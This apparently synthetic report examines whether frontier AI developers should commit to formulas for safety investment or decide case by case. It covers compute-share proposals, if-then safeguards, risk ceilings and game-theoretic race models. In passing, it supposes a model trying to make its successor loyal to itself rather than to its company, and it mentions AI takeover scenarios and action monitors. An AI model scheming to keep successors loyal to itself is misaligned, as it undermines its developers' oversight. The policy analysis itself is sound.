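# Pre-committed rules versus case-by-case decisions on AI safety investment under competition

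## What separates a rule from a case-by-case decision?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have to decide how much of their effort to put into making those systems safe. They can decide case by case, or they can commit in advance to a formula that raises the amount as their systems become more capable. The question is whether competing developers who commit to such a formula avoid the failures that case-by-case decisions produce, and whether that benefit justifies the difficulty of enforcing the formula, measuring its inputs and keeping to it after circumstances change.

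Only a few companies are in this position. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers, meaning those that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Together they probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share at roughly 10% to 15% at the end of 2025.

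### What safety costs a developer

Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff or time that a developer gives to making its AI systems safe instead of more capable or more profitable. Some of it goes to research and testing, and some to safeguards around models already in use. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, September 2026) describes about 30,000 AI agents working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, with a monitor that screens every action before the agent carries it out. Such a monitor needs its own computing power. Delay counts as investment too, since a finished model that spends another month in testing earns nothing in that month, while the developer's rivals keep working.

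Capability researchers want the same resources as safety researchers. Computing power is the clearest example, because a developer divides one pool of it among research, customers and other uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate the split with two example disclosures. A company that makes no effort to slow down gives 66% of its computing power to capability research, while one that does gives it 20%. People are scarce for a related reason. Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, and a developer needs researchers to come up with experiments worth running. A developer that runs short of chips can rent more, but it still has to choose whether to spend that money on safety work or capability work.

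Hard figures on the split between safety and capability work are rare. Anthropic disclosed that in one sample week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, as did about 12% of the part used by AI systems doing research themselves. Soni notes that the company counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability, which lowers the figures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that they also miss safety research that relies more on people than on chips. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the independent evaluator METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached any conclusion. The 6% figure still gives a sense of scale.

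Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) says the company expects its numbers would shift if developers coordinated on pacing, meaning deliberately slowing frontier capability so that safety work can keep up. What Anthropic does internally therefore depends partly on what it expects from its rivals.

### An invented formula and a budget meeting

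A rule is an advance commitment that ties safety investment or safeguards to something observable, such as measured capability. Discretion means deciding the amount each time based on circumstances. Neither implies a particular level of spending, since a cautious board with full discretion might give safety 30% of its resources, while a rule could fix the share at 1%.

A formula that follows capability needs a measure of it, and the most convenient is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI collects models' scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, and uses the models that have taken several of them to estimate how hard each benchmark is. It then fits one general capability score per model to all the data at once. This lets it compare models released years apart, even though the older tests are now too easy to distinguish new models. The scale has no maximum and is linear but arbitrary.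 Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so old scores can change slightly.

The frontier is the highest score any model has reached. Epoch's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed the model at 167. By November, Globaia's copy of the Epoch data listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Seven points is a large gain for about two months, since Epoch AI found the frontier advancing by 14 points a year since September 2024. However, one model is weak evidence of a new trend.

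Now take a formula, invented here purely for illustration:

safety share = 5% + 0.5 percentage points × (ECI − 165)

Under the formula, a developer gives 5% of its computing power to safety when its best model scores 165, 9.5% at 174, and 25% at 205. If the frontier rises 14 points a year from 174 in November 2026, it would reach 205 in early 2029. Globaia reports that METR found a much steeper slope for Anthropic's own models since October 2025, about 29 points a year on the company's version of the index. At that pace, the frontier would reach 205 around the end of 2027. The two versions of the index are not strictly comparable, but the example still shows why tying safety investment to capability is attractive. Faster progress raises the safety share sooner, without anyone having to make a new decision.

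Even this short formula has gaps. "Computing power" could mean everything the developer uses, including to serve customers, or only what it uses for research. Here it means the research part, so that the result is comparable with Anthropic's 6%. The score could be that of the developer's own best model or of the best model anywhere, which determines whether a lagging developer must set aside the same share of its computing power as the leader. The ECI has no ceiling, and at scores above 355 the formula would require more than 100% of the computing power, so a serious version would need a cap.

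If a developer raised safety's share of its research computing power from 5% to 25%, the share left for capability work would fall from 95% to 75%. Tadepalli borrows an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If no staff move, progress falls to (75/95)^0.45, or about 90% of its former speed, and a year's worth of progress takes about six weeks longer. If a matching share of the staff also moves to safety, progress falls to 79% of its former speed, and a year's worth takes about three months longer. The model is rough, and it assumes that safety research contributes nothing to capability, which is often untrue. But by Globaia's count, the top score has passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023, about once every four months, so a three-month delay is a serious handicap and even six weeks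 matters.

Another invented company instead sets its safety share at a yearly budget meeting. In January, when the company's best model is at 174, the head of safety asks for 9.5%. The head of research says this is the wrong year for that because a rival has just taken the lead. The finance director adds that the safety team left part of last year's computing power unused because it had too few people to run the experiments. They settle on 6% and agree to revisit it in twelve months.

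Nobody at the meeting behaved badly, and the finance director made a good point that the formula can't take into account. But the head of research can give the same answer every January, because a frontier developer nearly always has a close rival. Meeting only once a year is also a problem. Between September and November 2026, the formula would have taken a frontier developer from 6% to 9.5%, while a yearly meeting might not have been held in that time.

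The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma also fits the choice between rules and case-by-case decisions. People who decide at each budget meeting can wait for evidence, while those who adopt a formula have to guess beforehand what the evidence will call for.

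### Degrees of rule

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between a fixed formula and case-by-case decisions. They differ in how exact the formula is, what the amount invested in safety depends on, and how hard the arrangement is to change.

A promise to "invest adequately in safety" is among the least exact rules, because almost any amount is adequate on somebody's reading. An if-then commitment, which requires named safeguards once a model reaches a named capability, can specify the trigger precisely without specifying the cost. A minimum share sets the lowest permitted fraction of a budget or of computing power and lets the developer choose any amount above it. The invented formula, read as a minimum that rises, is about as exact as a rule gets, because anyone who knows the ECI can work out how much the developer must invest. The formula still requires judgement, but only when it is being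 drafted.

A rule can tie the amount of safety spending to the calendar, revenue, a rival's spending or capability. A share of revenue grows when business is good, whether or not the models have become more dangerous. Capability is closer to the source of the risk, but a general index can miss a particular danger. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain, so a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems but little else could leave the amount set by the invented formula unchanged. Some proposals therefore use a narrower trigger, such as IFP's proposal to shift resources once the automation of AI research passes a set threshold.

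How hard an arrangement is to change depends on who has to agree. A chief executive can withdraw an internal memo in an afternoon, but changing a contract with rivals requires their consent, and changing a statute requires a legislature. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but that most such efforts remain voluntary. Several American states now require developers to describe their safety practices in public. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports those laws but says that transparency alone is no longer enough. It is clearly not enough to set a level of safety investment, because a duty to publish a policy does not by itself determine how much safety the policy must require.

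Suppose a developer posts the invented formula on its website as a minimum and keeps the right to amend it. Its best model reaches 174, so it owes 9.5%. If its executives would have chosen 9.5% or more anyway, the formula has changed nothing. If they would have chosen 6%, they weigh complying against the drawbacks of posting a new version. If there are no drawbacks, they post one and spend 6%. In both cases the company spends what its executives would have chosen without the formula, so a policy that its author can freely rewrite is in effect a case-by-case decision.

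Rewriting a published formula usually harms the developer at least a little. Journalists notice, and employees who joined because of the promise may leave. The formula therefore constrains the developer somewhat, until the benefit of breaking it outweighs the embarrassment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the main pieces of evidence on how strong this constraint is in practice.

### What rivals add

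A developer without competitors could keep even a loose promise fairly easily. Competition makes this harder, and two ideas from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explain why.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Driving on the right is one, because a driver who switches to the left while everyone else stays on the right is worse off. Driving on the left is another, so a situation can have more than one equilibrium. People can end up in the worse of two, since a set of strategies can be an equilibrium even if all the parties would be better off changing together.

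The prisoner's dilemma is a game whose only equilibrium is worse for both players than another outcome they could have reached. Let two developers each choose a safety share of 5% or 25%, and let higher numbers stand for results that a developer likes better (the numbers are invented too):

| | Rival gives 25% | Rival gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer gives 25%** | 3 for each | 1 for the developer, 4 for the rival |
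| **Developer gives 5%** | 4 for the developer, 1 for the rival | 2 for each |

Whatever the rival gives, the developer does better by giving 5%. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival gives 25%, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival gives 5%. The rival reasons the same way, so both give 5% and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had at 25%. This can happen even if neither is greedy or careless about risk. Real developers may not face these payoffs, though. If each feared an accident enough to prefer matching a careful rival over outrunning it, so that the 3s became 5s, both giving 25% would also be an equilibrium, and the two might need little more than confidence in each other to reach it.

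A jointly announced rule that either developer can cancel without penalty leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged, so both go back to 5%. Dropping to 5% gains a developer one point whatever the rival does, so a penalty of more than one point for dropping makes 25% the better choice for both. The penalty has to apply to both developers. If only one is bound, it stays at 25% while its rival drops to 5%, and the bound developer gets 1, the worst payoff in the table.

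## Which formulas have been proposed?

Nobody can enforce a rule that doesn't state what a developer must do. Some proposals set an input, such as the share of a budget or of computing power that goes to safety. If-then commitments specify safeguards instead. The most ambitious proposal limits an outcome, the risk that a developer may impose on everyone else. Inputs are the easiest of these to measure, but a developer can spend the required amount and learn nothing useful.

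### Shares of budgets and computing power

The oldest of these numbers comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The proposal is a minimum share in its simplest form. It sets a fraction of a specified budget, has no trigger for changing that fraction, and relies on the companies and funders to comply.

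Like a share of revenue, a fixed share of the research budget grows with the company and not with the capability of its models. The *Science* version came out a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130 on the ECI, and its fraction would be the same today with the frontier at 174. A third is still a large share, which the invented formula wouldn't require until a developer's best model scored about 222. Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of research computing power and a research budget also includes salaries, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 6% and a third.

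*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a far more detailed scheme. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The team drafted the ideas in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on pacing. The team calls its proposals tentative and assumes that the federal government would enforce them.

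The central option divides up all of a company's computing power. For example, at least 70% would go to running finished models for outside customers (external inference), and at least 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes or to outside safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, less than a tenth of the 66% it gets in Dean and Larsen's example of a company that makes no effort to slow down.

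The 25% is a share of all the company's computing power, including the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of research computing power would be much higher. If customers get exactly 70%, 30% is left for all research, and safety's 25% of the total is about 83% of that. The comparable figure for Anthropic is 6%.

The customer minimum slows development while letting companies keep earning revenue, and the safety minimum directs some of the freed computing power to research that companies might otherwise neglect. The AI Futures Project notes that either minimum alone could control the pace of frontier development if the government set it high enough, and recommends both as a compromise between feasibility and safety. A company could evade the customer minimum if a friendly customer used its models to produce training data and sold the data back, so companies would have to agree not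 to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from their customers.

Outside auditors, with about as much access as a privileged employee, would check the split. They would confirm that the company had published its safety research, but would not judge whether the research was really about safety. The theory is that a company gains little from capability research that its rivals can read.

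The safety minimum would start at around 5%, so that little would go wrong even if companies in effect spent it all on capability. The government would adjust the publication rules until the research advanced safety without advancing capability much, and only then raise the minimum to about 25%. The group wants a pilot with a minimum of 5% to 20% in any case. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin sooner.

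The government would later adjust the minimums in response to changes in frontier capability, which it would track with something like the ECI, ideally including some private tests that companies can't prepare for. The proposal doesn't specify how far the minimums should move for a given gain in capability. Companies would therefore follow a rule, but the government would still decide case by case how strict to make it.

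The same document also contains an alternative and a stricter version, which sets the customer minimum at 100%. This amounts to a pause on training, since a company would have to leave idle any chip not serving customers. Staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might stockpile training data beforehand. The group regards a pause as a stopgap until the government has measures in place that allow training to resume.

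The alternative to setting shares is to impose a lag on the models developers use for AI research. Developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. Under this rule, they could use only models that had finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. The rule would not reallocate computing power or staff. Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks is workable after some trial and error.

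Under a fixed time lag, the capability gap grows with the speed of progress. If the frontier rises 14 ECI points a year, a model from nine months ago is about 10 points behind. At 29 points a year, the slope that METR reportedly found for Anthropic's own models, it is about 22 points behind. The rule therefore holds a developer back only a little if AI research speeds up slightly, but a great deal if it speeds up sharply. The AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt AI will soon accelerate its own development might therefore accept the lag, since they would expect it to make little difference. The group recommends choosing either the lag or the customer minimum, though a developer under the lag could still be required to devote a share of its computing power to published safety research.

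Dean and Larsen, writing for the same group in November 2026, instead proposed a cap on the share of computing power used for capability research, with audited accounts of how computing power is used. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about a year. A company could comply by using the other 85% to serve customers, so the cap does not require any safety investment.

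### The 25%-by-205 proposal

The published proposal most similar to the invented formula is a single author's post on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants developers to commit to giving 25% of their computing power to safety by the time the index reaches 205, and more as capability rises further. If they don't, ptd wants governments to press them to do so. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so at about 15 points a year, the index would reach 205 roughly two and a half years later.

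Both numbers come from comparisons with nuclear power. ptd says, citing industry documents, that safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and uses the midpoint as the share.

The derivation of 205 takes more steps. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear disaster, did about $700 billion in damage. The most damaging AI attack so far was arguably a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which did about $3 billion to $6 billion in damage. The strongest public model at the time was GPT-6 Astra, which the post puts at 169 ECI points, slightly above Epoch AI's September figure. To relate ECI points to danger, the post uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. That horizon used to double with each rise of about 5 ECI points, so the post assumes that danger also doubles every 5 points.

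Chernobyl did between 117 and 233 times as much damage as the Binance hack, depending on which estimate of the hack is right. That is between 6.9 and 7.9 doublings of danger. At 5 points per doubling, this adds 34 to 39 points to 169, for a score between 203 and 208. If the hack cost $4.5 billion, the middle of the range, the score is 205.

Doubling or halving either damage figure moves the result by only 5 points. The result depends much more on how many points it takes for danger to double. AI would reach the Chernobyl level at a score of 191 if danger doubled every 3 points, and at 242 if it doubled every 10. At 15 points a year, those scores are more than three years apart. The post gives no evidence that danger doubles whenever the time horizon does, and ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate.

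The starting point is also unreliable, because it is a single attack and its score is that of the strongest public model at the time, whether or not the attackers used that model. Damage also depends on the attackers' choice of target and the target's defenses, which the ECI doesn't measure.

As for the nuclear share, there is no particular reason for the right fraction to be the same in AI as in nuclear power. The nuclear figure is a share of capital cost, the cost of building a plant, and much of the safety portion goes to equipment that engineers already know how to design, such as containment buildings and backup cooling. An AI developer's computing power is a running expense, and much of the developer's safety spending goes to finding out what would work. The timing is also odd, because a nuclear plant has its safety equipment before it starts up, whereas the proposed commitment reaches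 the nuclear share only when AI has become, by the post's estimate, about as dangerous as the worst nuclear accident.

ptd does not claim that 25% is enough. The post cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that AI able to outdo top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive at about 210, only four months after 205 at the current pace, and concedes that 25% on the eve of such systems looks like a bad joke beside plans that hold capability research below 20%. Taken alone, a 25% safety share leaves up to 75% for everything else, capability research included. The argument for it is political. Companies might actually agree to a moderate commitment with a definite trigger, and it would set a precedent for stricter ones. That argument doesn't need the nuclear comparison, and it would serve equally well for 20% by 195.

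### Safeguards that a capability triggers

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank on international affairs, Holden Karnofsky explains how an if-then commitment would work. A developer that needs more time to prepare the required safeguards would have to delay releasing the model or developing it further. Karnofsky had helped METR work out the idea the year before.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, and very few of those people want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone who could use the model. The commitment therefore needs a tripwire, the capability that brings the safeguards into force. Karnofsky describes it through an imagined user who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise in the field. A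 model reaches the tripwire when its advice would give such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky does not define "catastrophically" exactly, but he offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point.

The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer that can't do both should not release such a model or even keep a copy. In practice, it would have to stop development when warning signs appeared, before the model could give such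 advice.

Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached the tripwire, because that would mean asking novices to use it to build and release a weapon. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. Most testers instead ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably no use as an adviser, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. To be safe, a commitment can take effect when tests show that a model is close to the tripwire, before there is proof that the model has reached it.

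How much the developer gives up depends on how hard the safeguards are to build. If it finds an inexpensive way to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions, it may give up very little. If it finds none, it has to hold back a finished model until it does, which could be a far greater loss than 25% of its computing power. Some of the spending comes well before the trigger. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic said several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of getting safeguards ready before the models that would need them.

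People who disagree about the future can still agree on such a commitment. It appeals to people who expect dangerous models soon because they expect it to bring in safeguards soon, and sceptics who expect such models late or never can accept it because they expect to give up little beyond the cost of testing. A fixed share doesn't appeal to sceptics in this way, because they would have to pay it from the first day.

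When the primer appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of roughly this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025. Google DeepMind's version listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards without matching them, so the company still had to choose its response case by case. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He outlined a possible path in which formal industry standards and outside audits would begin to matter within one or two years, and governments could write regulations perhaps two years after the primer, once the practices had proved workable.

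For the voluntary stage he suggested an escape clause, under which a developer may drop its commitment if a rival that has made none comes close to building more capable models. In the earlier payoff table, a developer that stays at 25% while its rival drops to 5% gets 1, and the clause lets it avoid that outcome. However, one uncommitted rival near the frontier can also release all the others from their commitments.

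A trigger of this kind can also redirect resources. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues describe a plan by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. The government would specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed one would get incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research, either into work that makes further automation safer or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. The authors are not certain that pacing research this way would do more good than harm, and for now they recommend only preparing for it.

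### A ceiling on risk

Supporters of shares, lags and safeguards use them as proxies for the risk of catastrophe. The last option in the AI Futures Project's document limits that risk directly. Each company would have to keep the existential risk from its operations (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) below a ceiling, such as 1% a month. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk from a company's plans for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

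The 1% comes from a hypothetical case in which AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from Automated Coder to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take over along the way. In this case, the United States could cut that chance to about 40% by regulating alone, without falling behind China. With three frontier companies, the group says, this averages roughly 1% per company per month.

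The arithmetic holds. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^54, or about 58%, so the cumulative risk is about 42%. A cumulative risk of exactly 40% would require a ceiling of 0.94% per company-month.

But the result depends on the length of the transition and the number of companies, which the ceiling doesn't control. The 18-month figure assumes a race at full speed, and pacing is supposed to make the transition longer. If the transition took three years with every company at its ceiling throughout, the cumulative risk would be about 66%, not far below the 75% without regulation. Keeping the risk at 40% over those three years would require a ceiling of about 0.47%. With five companies at the original ceiling, the risk over 18 months would be about 60%. A regulator would therefore have to combine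 the monthly ceiling for each company with a limit on the whole industry's total risk over the whole transition, or keep lowering the monthly ceiling.

The authors admit that even 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month is nearly 14,000 times that rate, and the accident would be far worse. The authors also warn that rapid progress might make even 1% hard to achieve. Since the early stages might carry less risk than the later ones, they would set the maximum for any one month above the 1% average. The US could also tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

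A risk ceiling has a clear advantage over a share because it responds to new evidence about risk. If a company caught its model trying to make the next model loyal to it rather than to the company, a share would still require the same amount of safety research. Under a ceiling, the assessors would raise their risk estimate, and the company would have to withdraw the model or otherwise bring the risk back down. The company could also speed up when it had good evidence of safety. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run version of this the best of its options, but recognizes that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could punish a company it disliked through judgements that nobody could prove to be biased.

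### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it fixes | Numbers | What triggers a change | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Input: share of AI research budget | At least one third | Nothing | Companies and public funders themselves |
| AI Futures Project, shares | Input: share of all computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, the latter starting at about 5% | Measured capability, by government decision | US government, through outside auditors |
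| AI Futures Project, lag | Input: age of models used in AI research | About nine months | Time, as newer models reach the required age | US government, through outside auditors |
| Dean and Larsen | Input: share of computing power for capability research | At most 15% | A more durable policy to follow within the year gained | Companies at first, with audited disclosures; possibly regulators later |
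| ptd | Input: share of computing power for safety | 25% by ECI 205, then more | ECI score | Companies themselves, or governments pressing them |
| Karnofsky | Safeguards | Example tripwire: more than a 10% chance of success for a novice with $50,000 and six months | A model at or near the tripwire | Companies at first, then auditors and regulators |
| Fist and colleagues | Input, after a capability trigger | Thresholds for the government to specify | Automation of AI research past a threshold | US government, through incentives |
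| AI Futures Project, ceiling | Outcome: existential risk per company | About 1% a month on average | New evidence, such as China's conduct | US government, through independent risk assessors |

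## Why does competition lower safety investment?

The earlier payoff table is based on the assumption that each developer does better by cutting its safety share to 5%, whatever its rival does. In race models, this follows from more basic assumptions, chiefly that safety work slows a developer down and that whoever builds a sufficiently powerful AI first gains a great deal. The models also show when the pressure to cut safety weakens or disappears, which helps determine how strict a rule would have to be.

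### A race between two teams

The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

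The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk, because the losers never finish.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, μ, the more skill matters relative to neglecting safety. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so the more capable team usually wins anyway when μ is 10, but the less careful team usually wins when μ is 0.1.

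Suppose two teams, with μ = 1 and e = 1, both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth 0.8 to it and a loss is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The team is 0.003 better off overall, and its rival has the same incentive to cut.

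As both teams keep cutting safety, a win becomes less likely to end well, so the gain from each further cut shrinks while the loss stays at 0.005. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain equals the loss, and neither team can do better by changing its level. The chance of disaster at this equilibrium is 50%.

Each team now has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance that its AI works, for an expected value of 0.25. If both had stayed at complete safety, each would still have won half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. But a team that stays at complete safety while its rival drops to 0.5 wins one race in eight, for an expected value of 0.125. A rule therefore has to bind both teams, as in the earlier payoff table.

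With n teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is μ / (e × n), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
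|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

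Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can act on it. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by skimping on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.3.

This is awkward for rules that depend on measured capability, such as the 25%-by-205 proposal, because they need public scores. Every developer can already see from the ECI roughly how far ahead or behind it is. In the model, that information does harm because teams are free to cut safety in response, and a binding rule would remove that freedom. The worst combination would be publishing the scores and letting each developer decide how to respond.

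Enmity depends on how much competitors stand to lose if a rival wins, as well as on dislike. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to firms and notes that a firm may well prefer a rival's success to a disaster if moving first brings only a modest advantage. The less the winner takes from everyone else, the lower e is, and the less reason anyone has to skimp on safety.

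### Racing at a loss

In Armstrong's model, a team's payoff is never below zero, so it never regrets entering. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows negative payoffs. Firms in its model divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts more of its resources to speed, and the risk of doom if AGI arrives rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

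An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the first firm to reach AGI safely earns 10, a disaster costs every firm 20, and two firms racing each other run a 30% risk of disaster. If each firm is equally likely to win, racing is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5 to each. If one firm drops out, its rival can take more care, and the risk falls to 20%. But the firm that left can no longer win and would still suffer from a disaster, so leaving is worth −0.2 × 20 = −4. Both firms therefore stay in the race, although both would prefer that nobody had entered it.

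A single firm with no rival would have an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the critical number in this example lies between one firm and two. A common rule that lowered the risk to 10% without ending the race would make the race worth 2.5 to each of the two firms. The reasoning fails if one firm's exit makes the world much safer; in this example, leaving is the better choice if it lowers the risk below 12.5%.

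UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, says that companies that warn about catastrophe while building AI as fast as they can aren't necessarily being inconsistent. They may welcome rules that bind everyone because such rules relieve the pressure to keep up. This shows only that self-interest can explain a company's support for regulation. A company might equally support rules because they burden smaller competitors.

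The economists also expect a firm that credibly commits to more safety to slow its rivals down. This gives even a firm acting alone a reason to adopt a rule, but the effect depends on rivals believing the commitment. They have little reason to believe a decision that the firm can reverse at its next budget meeting.

Theorists disagree about whether more competitors make matters worse. In an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, and additional ones reduce recklessness. The effect of adding firms evidently depends on modeling assumptions that nobody has settled empirically. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI but can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra computing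 power may allow more safety work, so limiting computing power isn't a reliable substitute for a rule about how developers use it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the size of these effects with a hypothetical case from the AI Futures Project, in which a transition involving three companies takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the share of computing power each company devotes to capability research at the level best for the companies jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

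The difference arises because each company wants to beat the others to the prize, and because each counts only its own share of the harm that its speed might cause. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk, but this figure depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

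These percentages are less informative than they look. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the intensity of the contest to whatever level produces that behavior. The contest has to account for much of this behavior because the other forces in the model are too weak to do so. If the transition is shorter than about 13 months, no level of intensity produces the assumed behavior.

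One of Gan's results bears directly on the 25% proposals. If every company had to give 25% of its computing power to safety but could still choose how fast to race, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Part of the reason is that the model assumes diminishing returns to computing power used for safety. Half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, so raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Slowing down gives safety researchers years of extra time. A minimum share would reduce the risk more if computing power helps safety research more than Gan assumes. Still, the result is a good reason to ask whether a rule on safety investment also limits capability research, as the AI Futures Project's combined minimums do.

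### A race in the laboratory

Models of this kind assume that decision-makers respond to payoffs correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a racing game for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed with one other participant's company. In every round, they chose either safe development, which advanced their company by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5.

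The choices also earned points in each round:

| | Opponent chooses safe | Opponent chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

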